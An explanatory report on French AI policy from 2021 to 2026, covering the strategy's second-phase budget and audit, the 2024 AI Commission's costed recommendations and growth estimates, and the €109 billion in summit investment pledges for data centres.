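# France's AI strategy since 2021: the second phase, the 2024 AI Commission and the Paris summit investments

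## The second phase of the national strategy, announced in 2021

France's national AI strategy is the French state's programme to fund AI research, train people, and promote the use of AI in industry and public services. Countries began drawing up such strategies in the mid-2010s, and France's dates from March 2018. The first phase ran from 2018 to 2022. The government announced the second in November 2021, and President Emmanuel Macron announced the third in February 2025.

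The strategy built on a report by Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, who later recalled at the Assemblée nationale that he had taken on the task in September 2017. When Macron launched the strategy, it had four strands: research and advanced training, open data, help for the sectors AI would affect most, and ethics.

In practice, the first phase was mainly about research. The state funded it from various existing budgets, and nobody kept a full account. The best reconstruction of the total, in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) by France's independent audit body, the Court of Auditors (Cour des comptes), is just under €1.3 billion, against €1.5 billion planned. Nearly half went to research: four interdisciplinary institutes known as 3IA (in Paris, Nice, Grenoble and Toulouse), research chairs, doctorates, and Jean Zay, a public supercomputer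 that opened near Paris in 2019. The government committed none of the €128 million it had planned for higher education below doctoral level.

### The plan of November 2021

On 8 November 2021 the research minister, Frédérique Vidal, and the junior minister for digital affairs, Cédric O, presented the second phase. Its title in that day's press pack (Ministère de l'Économie, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, 2021) was "Conquérir les talents et transformer notre potentiel scientifique en succès économiques", or "win over talent and turn our scientific potential into economic success". Ministers thought the first phase had kept researchers in France, and they now wanted the research to lead to companies and products.

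The second phase had three aims: to raise the nation's skills in AI, to make France a leader in embedded and trustworthy AI, and to speed up the use of AI across the economy. Embedded AI runs inside a car, a train or a factory machine instead of in a distant data centre. Trustworthy AI means systems that engineers can test, audit and certify. Elsewhere, the pack also lists frugal AI, which uses little energy and data, alongside these two. France has large car, aerospace, defence and energy companies that need embedded AI, and ministers believed that even the biggest digital companies did not yet dominate the market.

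The targets for 2025 were a mixed bag. Some counted things the state could largely bring about by paying for them:

- places for at least 2,000 undergraduates, 1,500 master's students and 200 extra doctorates a year
- fifteen leading scientists recruited from abroad by January 2024
- 400 small and mid-sized firms helped to adopt AI (500 on a later page of the same pack)

Other targets were mostly outside the government's control. Ministers wanted at least one French institution to rank among the top internationally, and France to hold 10 to 15% of the world market for embedded AI by 2025.

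The government gave more than one total for the budget on the same day. The text of the Ministère de l'Économie's pack gives €2.22 billion over five years, but the table a page later adds up to €2,137 million, made up of €1,545 million in public money, €506 million from private partners and €86 million in European funding. The accompanying press release (Ministère de l'Économie, *Nouvelle phase de la stratégie nationale d'intelligence artificielle*, 2021) repeats the table but rounds the total to €2 billion. The Court of Auditors' figures of €2.1 billion in total and €1.5 billion from the state come from the table. The ministry never explained why the text's total is about €83 million higher. It seems most likely that the ministry counted the European money twice, which would give €2,223 million, but this is a guess.

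A less visible detail matters more for what follows. The €1,545 million did not all come from the state's investment plans. On the ministry's breakdown, €700 million was to come from France 2030, the €54 billion investment plan that Macron had announced a month earlier, and €557 million from an older investment programme that the government later folded into France 2030. The remaining €288 million was a mixture of ordinary ministry and agency budgets, European funds and local government money. Investment-plan money therefore came to about €1,257 million. (Even this is not quite firm, since another page of the pack puts the older programme's share at €648 million.)

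### How the plan changed

The government launched the second phase without evaluating the first. The Court of Auditors published a study of the research strand in April 2023, seventeen months after the second phase was announced. The committee that oversees the state's investment programmes did not assess the first phase in its June 2023 review of France 2030. An evaluation could have drawn lessons from the AI Challenges, an early scheme in which companies and public bodies sponsored the development of AI tools for their own needs but adopted them in about one case in ten.

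In 2023, public finances tightened and the government reallocated money within France 2030. It ended some schemes that it judged unconvincing and shrank others. The largest item in the programme, the university-led centres for research and training known as AI Clusters, lost a fifth of its budget. The government also cut IA Booster, which helped ordinary firms adopt AI, from €25 million to €10 million.

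The third change was OpenAI's release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. The 2021 plan had no line for generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound on request. The strategy's research programme, designed from late 2021 after a wide consultation of scientists, did not treat it as a priority either. Large language models were already known in France. The Ministère de l'Économie mentioned in its 2021 pack that the largest project then running on the Jean Zay supercomputer was a giant multilingual language model, built by a consortium under the Franco-American start-up Hugging Face. That model, BLOOM, performed about as well as its contemporary GPT-3, according to the Court of Auditors, but nobody had the job of gathering companies and money around it to make a product.

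In early 2023 the national coordinator for AI, an official with a staff of roughly one deputy, made it a fourth priority. The measures that followed moved at very different speeds:

- **Extending Jean Zay (€40 million).** The government announced this in June 2023 and committed the money by December. The work more than tripled the machine's capacity, from 37 to 126 petaflop/s (a petaflop/s is a million billion operations a second).
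- **"Digital commons" for generative AI (€58 million).** This call for projects, meant to produce shared resources such as open models, also dates from June 2023. The first commitments took a year.
- **Partnerships between suppliers and users of generative AI (€27 million).** The government announced these in April 2024 and had committed nothing by the end of June 2025.

The extension of Jean Zay was the quickest of the three, probably because the machine already existed and had an operator. Even so, demand for the enlarged machine is more than five times what it can supply.

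By this point the main aim of the second phase had become spreading AI through the economy, though the Court of Auditors notes that nobody had clearly written this down. In 2024 officials settled on four indicators: the number of people trained, France's research ranking, the money French AI start-ups raise, and the share of firms using AI. These do not include the earlier target of 10 to 15% of the embedded AI market. Embedded and generative AI are now both measured by start-up fundraising, which is a poor measure of whether French chips and software are ending up in cars.

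### Programmed, committed and paid

The programme that came out of all this was worth €1,055 million. Public money of this kind passes through three stages. The state first programmes it, which means setting it aside in the plan. It then commits it, by a legal promise to a particular project. Finally it pays. The Court of Auditors' figures for 30 June 2025, in millions of euros, look like this:

| Priority | Programmed | Committed | Paid | Paid as share of programmed |
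|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and higher training | 687.9 | 525.4 | 136.3 | 20% |
| Embedded, frugal and trustworthy AI | 221.0 | 185.0 | 95.3 | 43% |
| Generative AI and computing | 136.2 | 109.2 | 50.2 | 37% |
| Adoption by businesses | 10.0 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 75% |
| Total | 1,055 | 830 | 289 | 27% |

The 35% figure that people quote from the report is the share of committed money that the state had paid, €289 million out of €830 million. It is easy to misread as a share of the whole programme because the summary gives it directly after the €1.1 billion total. The state had legally committed about 79% of the programme's €1,055 million and paid about 27%.

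Nearly a third of the money paid, about €90 million, went to just two items: the Jean Zay extension and a contribution to a European microelectronics project. None of the €36 million for INESIA, the national institute for evaluating AI models, had been committed.

The final programme fell short of what the government announced in 2021, but by less than the third that the Court reports. That figure compares €1,055 million, which counts only France 2030 money, with €1,545 million, which includes €288 million from ministries, Europe and local government. Compared with the €1,257 million of investment-plan money announced in 2021, the cut is closer to 16%. The annual comparison, €280 million committed per year in 2023–2025 against €520 million planned, may also overstate the shortfall, because the higher figure seems to spread the original €1.5 billion over three years, whereas ministers had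 promised it over five.

Officials have estimated that France 2030 as a whole had committed €3.4 billion to AI by the end of 2024, four times what the strategy itself had committed six months later. The estimate comes from "Convergence IA", an exercise that looks for AI spending across all the investment plan's programmes, including about twenty sectoral strategies. It also counts technologies that AI depends on, such as cloud computing, data storage, electronics, 5G networks and energy supply, including nuclear power. A health project that uses machine learning can count towards a total like this even if nobody decided to fund it as AI policy. The €3.4 billion estimate includes the strategy's own spending, so adding it to the strategy's €1,055 million budget would count that money twice. The Court does not accept the wider exercise as an overall public policy on AI.

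### The AI Clusters

The AI Clusters account for more than a third of the programme and exhibit most of its problems. The plan was to turn the 3IA institutes and their rivals into a single network of strong, university-led centres for teaching and research. The corresponding line in the Ministère de l'Économie's 2021 pack was €500 million over five years. The Court of Auditors starts from a later figure of €450 million over seven years, which the government cut to €360 million over five.

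The cuts to funding and duration partly offset each other. Spread evenly, €450 million over seven years is €64 million a year, and €360 million over five is €72 million. The main loss for the centres was time, which is a serious loss in research and teaching. In 2023, the Court had already complained that four-year funding for the 3IA institutes was too short and that comparable German centres could plan further ahead. The renegotiation also forced applicants to narrow their projects midway through the selection.

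The government announced the scheme in November 2021, the universities submitted their bids about a year later, and the first commitments followed in November 2024. The selection was slow partly because any France 2030 investment above €15 million needs the approval of an executive committee and then of the Prime Minister, which alone takes months. Officials also went back and forth with the applicants over quality, and decisions waited for political confirmation at annual events such as the Vivatech trade fair. In the meantime, the state gave the 3IA institutes bridging money so that they could keep working.

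The state chose nine clusters with the help of an international jury. Four are the old 3IA institutes, three had developed outside that label, and two are new, one in Rennes and one covering Lorraine and Strasbourg. Grants run from €20 million to €75 million. By the end of June 2025 the state had committed the full €360 million and paid €61 million, or 17%. The five-year contracts were then at most eight months old, and the delay in this case came before they were signed.

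The clusters did better than expected on private funding. The call for bids required partners to contribute at least 20%. Eight of the nine clusters exceeded that, and the ninth, in Toulouse, met it exactly. Most fall between 33% and 48%, with partners including Airbus, Thales, Capgemini, L'Oréal, Meta and Huawei. Paris-Saclay and Côte d'Azur are far higher, at 220% and 222%. These percentages only make sense as shares of the state grant. On that reading, the nine funding plans include roughly €210 million of private money, over 40% of it in those two clusters. These figures are planned contributions and do not show how much the companies have paid.

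The clusters are supposed to train about 101,600 people a year by 2030, up from 39,200 in 2023. The Court's main doubt is about who will teach them, because the grants mostly pay for temporary contracts and a university cannot run a permanent degree course on those. The government planned to address this with €40 million for chairs, on condition that universities create permanent posts, but it postponed the scheme to the third phase.

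### What the Court concluded, and the government's side

The Court of Auditors is positive, at times warmly, about research, computing and start-ups. France rose from thirteenth to fifth in the Global AI Index, a ranking of countries, between September 2024 and September 2025. It has more than 4,000 AI researchers. The number of AI start-ups has doubled since 2021 to over 1,000, and they raised almost €2 billion in 2024. At the start of 2023, one French company was working on generative models like ChatGPT's, and soon afterwards about ten were active in the wider field.

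It is much harder to establish how much of this the second phase caused. The Court considers it too early to judge lasting effects. The clusters, for instance, received their first commitments in November 2024, so they can hardly explain a rise in the rankings that was complete by the following September. The strategy's more plausible contributions are the computing time on Jean Zay, the slow build-up of research since 2018, and the national coordinator's regular meetings with founders who had not yet decided where to set up. Private investors were also investing heavily in AI almost everywhere in these years, and no one has tried to separate the effect of that investment from the strategy's.

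The negative half of the verdict concerns non-specialists. The second phase was supposed to spread AI through the economy, but it gave 1% of its budget to helping firms adopt AI, and IA Booster was the only programme for doing so. Over 20,000 people attended its webinars and online courses, some 700 firms paid for a diagnosis of where AI could help them, and about 120 went on to have a consultant draw up a plan. A final stage, in which firms would have tried out a tool with support, never happened for lack of money. The state met its 2021 target of "accompanying" 400 firms if the diagnoses count, but not if only the consultants' plans do.

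Schools and universities outside the AI specialisms fared no better. The strategy's France 2030 money did not cover school teaching. An official mission on AI in higher education estimated that its recommendations would cost €300 million to €500 million over five years, but no one had budgeted for this when the Court reported in November 2025. The strategy provided no money for the civil service from 2023 onwards. The state's digital directorate continued with what it could do cheaply. One of its tools, Albert API, gives ministries access to open models, and more than 200 public digital products now use it. But the directorate's first experiment with a generative assistant, for staff at local public service counters, had serious problems with answer quality and source tracing. About a third of Villani's 2018 recommendations have still largely not been carried out.

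Yet the same report cites Microsoft research that places France among the five countries where people use AI most. The auditors attribute this partly to informal channels, as people took up AI without waiting for a programme. The neglect may therefore have done less damage than one might fear, or a lot of AI use in firms, schools and offices may be happening without training or rules. The report's chapters on education point towards the second reading.

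The Court publishes the ministries' replies to its drafts in an annex, and its report also includes some of the administration's reasoning. The administration attributes the delays partly to the need to examine projects properly. Officials chose to cut back IA Booster because they thought that backing strong French AI start-ups, whose products could reach many firms quickly, would do more for adoption than advising firms one at a time. The national coordinator's office now describes IA Booster's results as mixed and doubts that it was correcting a real market failure. The argument for backing start-ups is reasonable, but it depends on their products reaching ordinary firms, and the Court finds that the hoped-for acceleration did not take place.

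The government had been more confident in public. In its press pack for the third phase (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA*, 2025), published nine months before the audit, it credited the strategy pursued since 2018 with making France a champion of AI. In a written question to the minister for AI (*Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*), the deputy Antoine Valentin has since compared the government's announcements with the auditors' findings.

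The same press pack gives a figure of "more than €2.5 billion" invested since 2018. The state programmed slightly more than €2.5 billion for the two phases (€1,527 million and €1,055 million), but had committed about €2.1 billion by the middle of 2025. A Sénat report puts the strategy's cost at €2.4 billion. This matches the sum of the Court's rounded figures, €1.3 billion committed in the first phase and €1.1 billion programmed in the second, though the unrounded amounts add up to about €2.3 billion.

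## The AI Commission's report of March 2024 and what the government adopted

In September 2023, while officials were adding generative AI to the second phase one measure at a time, the government set up the AI Commission, a group of outside experts, to propose a new plan. The commission gave its report to Macron in March 2024. *AI: Our Ambition for France* makes 25 recommendations and gives a cost for each.

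### The members and their diagnosis

The Commission had fifteen members. Its chairs were Philippe Aghion, an economist who studies innovation, and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure and later became Macron's envoy for the Paris summit. Several others worked for companies with a direct stake in AI policy. Arthur Mensch ran Mistral AI, a French developer of large language models. Yann LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, and Joëlle Barral worked at Google DeepMind. Cédric O, who had presented the second phase as a minister in 2021, by then advised Mistral and held shares in it. The Commission also included public-sector researchers, a law professor and a trade union official, Franca Salis-Madinier.

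The members met weekly for about six months, helped by fifteen rapporteurs. They heard some 600 experts and interested parties and collected about 7,000 answers to an online consultation. The final text represents what they called a majority consensus, so individual members did not necessarily agree with all of it.

Critics objected to the members' interests, and a counter-report appeared with a title that echoed the Commission's, *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("AI: our fears for France"). The objection to the members' interests has some force. Mistral was an obvious candidate for most of the help that the Commission proposed for start-ups, and the Commission's support for open models suited both Mistral and Meta, which let anyone download theirs. But the members also called for tougher competition policy against the American giants, two of which employed members of the Commission, and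 for developers to disclose their use of copyrighted training data. The members sat in a personal capacity, and in 2023 few people in France had built a large language model without working for a company that sold one.

The Commission concluded that France and Europe were falling behind in AI as they had with the internet. Only 10 of the world's 100 most valuable technology companies at the end of 2023 were European. GDP per person grew by 29% in the United States between 2001 and 2022 and by 14% in France, and the Commission attributed much of the difference to digital technology. One American company had 80% of the market for designing graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI models. Most French firms would get AI through cloud computing, but only 30% used it, compared with 45% in Germany and over 70% in the Nordic countries.

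Venture capital investment in AI in 2022 was $56.8 billion in the United States and $2.8 billion in France, a ratio of about twenty to one. The Commission estimated that France was investing three or four times less relative to the size of its economy. This estimate is probably somewhat high. The American economy was about nine times as large as the French one at market exchange rates, so the adjusted ratio is just over two to one, or about three to one after accounting for price differences between the countries.

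### What the Commission recommended

The best-known proposal for companies was a €10 billion "France & AI" fund, to be created by the end of 2024 with €7 billion from large companies and €3 billion from the state. It would invest in AI start-ups and help smaller firms adopt the technology. If all of the roughly 250 largest French-controlled companies joined, each would contribute about €25 million. For the longer term, the Commission wanted to change the tax treatment of life insurance, which holds much of French households' savings, so that more of that money would go into innovation.

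On computing power, the members proposed a bulk purchase for French and European users, public guarantees that new data centres would have customers, help with connecting them to the grid, and a tax credit for companies that rented computing power in France. They also set a target of at least 30,000 top-end GPUs from private suppliers, which they worked out from the number of companies they wanted France to be able to support by 2026:

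- 5 companies training the next generation of general models, with 2,000 GPUs each
- 50 companies adapting models to specialised uses, with 200 each
- 1,000 companies simply using models, with 10 each

Each group therefore needs 10,000 chips. The chips would draw 21 megawatts. The target was modest even then, since Meta alone planned to buy 300,000 such chips in 2024. The Commission noted that hosting one or two centres for a digital giant would easily double the target. Within a year, the government was trying to attract gigawatt-scale data centres.

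The proposals on data mostly concerned the CNIL, France's data protection authority. European law generally lets organisations process personal data on their own responsibility, subject to later checks, but France still required prior authorisation for much research on health data. The Commission wanted to abolish that requirement, speed up the CNIL's replies and add innovation to its mandate. For books, films and broadcasts, the Commission proposed a platform where AI developers could find and negotiate with rights holders. The national audiovisual archive alone holds about 100 times as much data as Common Crawl, a partial copy of the web that developers use for training.

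The Commission proposed AI training for everyone, from schoolchildren to retired people, with public debates in "AI cafés" and AI content in all higher education courses. It expected France to need about 56,000 people a year to develop AI by 2034, and another 25,000 to apply it in fields like law or biology. For public researchers, who were spending at least a third of their time on administrative tasks, it proposed an "AI exception", an experiment that would guarantee response times to their requests, raise their pay and make it easier to work part-time with companies. It also wanted to at least double public funding for AI research.

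The most ambitious proposals were international. A treaty would create a World AI Organization to set binding standards for AI systems and their audits, and to assess the state of knowledge as the IPCC does for climate. States and intergovernmental bodies would hold half the seats, with the rest shared among researchers, companies, public-interest organisations and local territories. A separate International Fund for Public Interest AI would spend about €500 million a year on projects such as open AI services and independent research. Under the "1% AI" mechanism, everyone investing heavily in computing power would offer 1% of it to developing countries.

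### Where the money would go

The headline figure was €5 billion of public money a year for five years, or about 0.3% of public spending. The individual items add up to €27.4 billion, nearly €5.5 billion a year. They fall into these groups:

| Purpose | Main items over five years | Total (€ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and industry | Semiconductors 7.7; companies and the investment fund 3.6; computing power 1.0 | 12.3 | 45% |
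| Public services | State digital systems 5.5; health 3.0; schools 1.0 | 9.5 | 35% |
| Spreading AI in the economy | Use by firms 2.6; culture and media 0.06 | 2.7 | 10% |
| Training, research and public debate | Higher and secondary education 1.2; "AI exception" 1.0; continuing training 0.2 | 2.5 | 9% |
| Governance | Global governance 0.3; evaluation of AI systems 0.015 | 0.3 | 1% |
| Other | Environment 0.1; data, talent and heritage 0.06 | 0.2 | under 1% |

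The largest item by far is a European semiconductor industry, which is not among the six main lines of action in the report's summary. Public services come second, although the Commission gave more prominence to the fund and computing power. The €300 million for global governance would cover at most an eighth of the proposed international fund's spending over five years, so other countries and donors would have had to pay for most of it.

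Even €7.7 billion is not much for semiconductors. When the chairs appeared before parliament's joint office for science and technology assessment (OPECST), the deputy Alexandre Sabatou pointed out that Nvidia had spent about as much on research and development in 2023 alone. Neither chair answered that point directly, according to OPECST's record of the hearing, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024). The report argued that Europe should aim at the next generation of chips, for running models and for embedded AI, rather than compete with Nvidia on the current one.

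### How much growth?

The Commission based its economic case for this spending on comparisons with earlier technologies. If AI raises productivity as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, annual productivity growth would rise by 1.3 percentage points. If its effect matches that of digital technology in the United States in the late 1990s and early 2000s, the increase would be 0.8 points. The Commission added these figures to France's expected growth of 1.35% a year and concluded that GDP in 2034 would be €250 billion to €420 billion higher than without AI.

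The calculation can be reconstructed by compounding growth over ten years. An economy grows by 14.4% at 1.35% a year, by 23.7% at 2.15%, and by 29.9% at 2.65%. Compared with the lowest rate, the two higher rates add 9.4% and 15.5% of starting GDP. That is €252 billion and €420 billion for a starting GDP of about €2,700 billion, roughly France's at the time. The claim that AI "could double" French growth is therefore true only at the top of the range, since the annual growth rate rises by about 60% at the bottom.

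The Commission treated this as a one-off gain that would stop once the whole economy had adopted AI. AI might also raise growth permanently by speeding up research, but the Commission thought that effect was impossible to quantify.

The lower figure, 0.8 points, is the weak point because it comes from the American experience of digital technology, a wave the Commission itself concluded France had largely missed. A cautious estimate would start from what happened in France. The figure is better understood as what France might gain if it does as well with AI as the United States did with digital technology, which is presumably why the members thought the spending necessary.

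Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reached a far lower number two months later. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. He built this up from individual tasks:

1. About 20% of the economy's tasks are exposed to AI.
2. Companies will find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
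3. AI saves about 27% of labour costs on such tasks, judging by early experiments. Labour is only part of the cost, so the total saving is about 14%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

Extra investment would bring the gain in GDP to between 0.9% and 1.6%, or roughly €30 billion to €50 billion by 2034.

Aghion and Simon Bunel, who had been one of the Commission's rapporteurs, replied in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* in June 2024. The paper kept the historical estimate of 0.8 to 1.3 points and also ran Acemoglu's formula with different inputs, which gave results from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, with a median of 0.68. The formula therefore does not rule out a large effect, but the median is still below the Commission's range.

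Acemoglu and the Commission disagree mainly about how many tasks AI can affect, and how many of those will be worth automating within ten years. They differ less about how much AI helps a worker who uses it. Acemoglu's 27% draws on some of the same experiments that the Commission cited, including one in which customer service agents became 14% more productive in their first month with an AI assistant. Estimates of how many tasks AI can affect vary enormously, and an IMF study that the Commission quoted puts 60% of jobs in the highly exposed category. Acemoglu's 23% for the share worth automating comes from research on computer vision, and it should rise as AI gets cheaper. His calculation also leaves out new products and faster research, which a comparison with electricity includes automatically.

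In its chapter on jobs, the Commission conceded part of Acemoglu's argument. It noted that studies of exposure to AI overstate its impact because they assume that firms will automate everything they can, which would be far from profitable. The same caution applies to estimates of AI's effect on growth.

### Jobs and catastrophic risk

The Commission expected AI to be good for employment overall. It compared 321 French firms that adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 with 897 that did not, and found that employment grew faster among the adopters, but that firms using AI for administration or marketing cut intermediate administrative and commercial jobs. The Commission also cited research by the International Labour Organization to argue that AI could directly replace only about 5% of jobs but would change many more.

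The comparison of firms is useful but cannot establish how AI affects employment overall. It covers the years before ChatGPT, and the firms that adopted AI may have grown by taking customers from other firms, which then lost jobs. The Commission acknowledged both problems and also cited a study showing that freelancers on an American platform lost work and income after ChatGPT came out.

The commission wrote that today's AI "will not lead to the end of humanity" and that generative AI did not seem to make biological or chemical weapons easier to produce than an online search did. It argued that an existential threat was hypothetical and might never materialise, so the whole approach to AI could not be based on it. But the commission expected machines to gradually surpass people in more and more areas, and wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems to spot new risks.

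Evaluation was to get only €15 million over five years, about 0.05% of the plan. The Commission also argued that the regulators of each sector should enforce the EU's AI Act, with some shared technical help, rather than a single French authority. It was careless in citing the opposing case. It described the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, but its footnote cites a separate open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models.

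### The hearing of 26 March 2024

Two weeks after delivering the report, the chairs defended it before deputies and senators. Aghion put the growth estimate at about one percentage point a year for ten years. He said France had so far committed around €3 billion of public money to AI over eight years. The proposed €5 billion a year is about thirteen times that rate.

Christine Lavarde, a senator who co-chaired the hearing, had said in her opening remarks that investment on this scale raised questions about the sustainability of public finances. Aghion argued that public spending would rise by more than €200 billion over five years anyway, and that the state only had to choose which parts should grow faster. He also argued that growth from AI would help to repay the public debt, which depends on the growth estimate being roughly right. Another senator, David Ros, then raised the budget cuts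 the government had announced, notably in research and higher education, which he counted among the kinds of spending Aghion had just defended.

Bouverot told OPECST that the members regretted not dealing better with AI's environmental impact, and Aghion thought the subject probably needed its own report. Nobody had been assigned to carry out the Commission's costed plan. When a deputy asked who would oversee the recommendations, Bouverot turned the question back to parliament and suggested a review every six months.

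### What the government took up

The Commission had asked for a new strategy by the end of June 2024. Macron dissolved the Assemblée nationale that month, France changed prime minister twice before the end of the year, and the strategy's third phase did not come until February 2025.

The government adopted the commission's general direction and several of its cheaper ideas. It supported AI cafés, used the AI Clusters to train more people, and created INESIA to evaluate AI systems. It also adopted the goal of making France a major centre of computing power, but relied mainly on private investors, whose pledges made up most of the €109 billion announced at the summit.

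Two of the large proposals survived in altered form. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, said in February 2025 that it would invest up to €10 billion in AI by 2029. The amount matches the proposed "France & AI" fund, but the plan lacks the €7 billion from large companies that was central to the original design. Current AI, a foundation launched at the summit, closely resembles the proposed international fund. It started with $400 million and has a target of $2.5 billion over five years, about the amount the Commission had in mind. Martin Tisné, a member of the Commission, leads it. The summit did not create a World AI Organization.

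The third phase did not come with €5 billion a year of public money. Its main programme for businesses, "Osez l'IA" ("Dare to use AI"), followed in July 2025 with €200 million. The government wants all large companies, 80% of small and medium-sized firms and half of the smallest firms to use AI by 2030. The programme relies on awareness campaigns, training and advice, including a network of 300 business "ambassadors". Its budget is twenty times that of the second phase's IA Booster, but the Commission had budgeted €2.6 billion for the same purpose.

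The gap is also wide for public services, where the Commission wanted €5.5 billion for the state's digital capacity. Ariane, which the government created by decree in November 2026, runs the state's digital systems and does not regulate AI developers.

In June 2026 the government announced a further €655 million for AI. This is about 2.4% of the Commission's full five-year plan. Even if the state spent it all in one year, it would be 13% of the annual amount the Commission had asked for. Adding "Osez l'IA" brings the total to €855 million, about two months of the spending the Commission proposed. The €655 million is hard to identify in the 2027 budget bill, so it is difficult to tell how much of it is new money.

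## The €109 billion announced at the Paris summit and what has been built

On 9 February 2025, the eve of the AI Action Summit in Paris, Macron announced on television that investors would put €109 billion into AI in France. In his speech the next day, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), he said the whole sum was private investment. By May the government was using the more careful term "intentions d'investissement" (investment intentions). The term appears in Choose France's *8e édition du Sommet* (2025), the press pack for a summit that Macron has hosted since 2018 to attract foreign companies.

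### Who pledged what

Stargardter, a Reuters journalist, listed many of the pledges at the time, using information from the Élysée and the companies. SiliconANGLE's *France announces €109B investment to boost AI ecosystem* (2025) gives amounts for two more investors, Bpifrance and Iliad.

| Investor | Amount (€ billion) | Purpose and terms |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, starting with the investment fund MGX | 30–50 | A giant AI campus, under an agreement between the two states announced days before the summit |
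| Brookfield (Canada) | 20 | AI infrastructure by 2030, including 15 for data centres |
| Bpifrance | up to 10 | Investment in AI by 2029 |
| Fluidstack | 10 | First phase of a supercomputer; a memorandum with the government |
| Digital Realty (United States) | up to 6 | Data centres around Paris and in Marseille |
| Apollo (United States) | about 4.8 | First tranche of energy investments linked to AI |
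| Iliad | 3 | Contribution from a French telecoms group |
| Amazon (United States) | 1.2 | Cloud computing; first pledged in May 2024 |
| Equinix (United States) | 0.6 | Data centres; first pledged in May 2024 |
| Mistral AI | "billions" | Its own data centre south of Paris |

Without Mistral, these pledges total €86 billion to €106 billion, depending on the Emirati figure. The government must therefore have counted the Emirati pledge at or near €50 billion, unless Mistral, Orange, Thales and the other participants without a published amount together accounted for more than €20 billion. The total is best read as a maximum, spread over about five years and in some cases longer.

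Very little of the €109 billion was state spending, but it was not entirely private either, since the state-owned Bpifrance accounts for about 9% of the total.

### The comparison with Stargate

Macron said the pledges were the French equivalent of Stargate, adding, "It's the same ratio." OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and MGX had announced Stargate in January 2025 as a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres.

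The figures support his claim. At the exchange rate of the time, Stargate was worth about €485 billion, or €1,430 for each of the 340 million people in the United States. France's €109 billion was €1,600 for each of its 68 million people. The French total was about 3.7% of GDP, compared with 1.7% for Stargate.

Stargate and the €109 billion are not directly comparable, because Stargate was one project among many in the United States, while the €109 billion included nearly everything that anyone had offered France. *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*, a 2025 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the AI industry's capital spending that year at over $300 billion. That is about 1% of American GDP, although some of the money went to other countries. France's pledges, spread over five years, come to about 0.75% of French GDP a year. The $300 billion was actual investment, whereas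 Stargate and the €109 billion were announcements.

The Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025), a Paris think tank, thought €109 billion was too little and estimated that France needed €250 billion to €300 billion.

### From a pledge to a working data centre

A developer first needs a large plot of land near a high-voltage line, in a place where the local authorities will accept it. Power is usually the slowest part. For sites needing 400 megawatts (MW) or more, the grid operator RTE designed a "fast-track" procedure, which the energy regulator approved in May 2025:

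1. RTE checks that a site can have a large connection quickly, and the government temporarily reserves the capacity.
2. The landowner awards the site to a project, which gets the reserved capacity with it.
3. The developer signs a connection contract. RTE guarantees the power by a certain date, and the developer gives technical and financial guarantees in return.
4. Both sides complete their studies, obtain their permits and build.

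Even this takes three or four years, so the first connections are due in 2028 or 2029.

The developer also needs a building permit, an environmental permit and sometimes an exemption from the rules on protected species. The state has much less influence over whether it can raise the money, buy the chips and find customers. How a developer gets chips and customers depends partly on its business model. Digital Realty leases out its data centres, so its tenants can bring their own machines. The Emirati-backed campus has the chip designer Nvidia and Mistral as partners, which gives it a supplier and a likely user from the start.

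### What the state contributes

The government's main contribution is helping investors find sites. It had identified 35 possible sites by the time of the summit and 65 by May 2025, ten of them suitable for projects above 250 MW. A task force of officials works with RTE to help investors choose among the sites.

Low-carbon electricity is the other attraction. Macron told investors that France's answer to the American slogan "drill, baby, drill" was "plug, baby, plug". About 95% of French electricity production is low-carbon, mostly nuclear, and the country exported a net 89 terawatt-hours in 2024. That surplus could power about 10 gigawatts (GW) of data centres all year if it were available at every hour, but developers had asked for 28.6 GW by January 2026, nearly three times as much.

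Besides spending directly on these projects, the state gives up some revenue to support them. According to the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, large data centres can get €10.50 per megawatt-hour off their electricity tax, subject to environmental conditions, and heavy users with steady demand can get €5.70 per megawatt-hour off grid charges. A site that qualified for both and drew a constant gigawatt would save about €140 million a year.

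Parliament passed a law to simplify economic life in April 2026, after two years of work. The law allows large data centres to be designated "projects of major national interest", a status that France created for factories in 2023. The state can then change local planning documents itself, issue the building permit with the municipality's agreement, give the site priority for a grid connection and make an exemption from species-protection rules more legally secure. In February 2025 the government had planned to remove one of the two levels of court for challenges to data centres, and expected this to save nine to eighteen months.

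### What had been delivered by the end of 2026

The government's updates give figures for sites and gigawatts but not for euros spent. The most useful, Ministère de l'Économie's *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026), was published on 30 January 2026. By then, developers had secured 26 of 63 suitable sites. They were seeking 28.6 GW, of which 5.8 GW (about 20%) had both a site and a commitment on grid connection.

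By June, 11 of the 13 investors that had announced data centres at the 2025 summits had at least one site, according to Choose France's *9e édition du Sommet* (2026). This press pack twice gives the power secured by the end of 2025 as 6 GW and once as 15 GW. The 6 GW figure agrees with the January count and is almost certainly right.

The first fast-track grid connection contract was signed on 26 January 2026 for the Emirati-backed campus at Fouju, a village south-east of Paris. The initial capacity is 700 MW, half of the 1.4 GW that MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia want there by 2030.

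**Permits.** Digital Realty had a building permit for its €2 billion campus at Dugny, north of Paris, by May 2025.

Digital Realty had also started work on a €300 million data centre in Marseille by then, and Mistral had said at the summit that it was already building its own. Brookfield planned to begin construction in 2026 at Cambrai, in northern France, with an initial capacity of at least 300 MW that might later reach 1 GW. On 1 June 2026, the government described Fouju as under construction. Four days later, *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an AFP report in Terra Daily, still called it "planned". Preparatory work may explain the difference.

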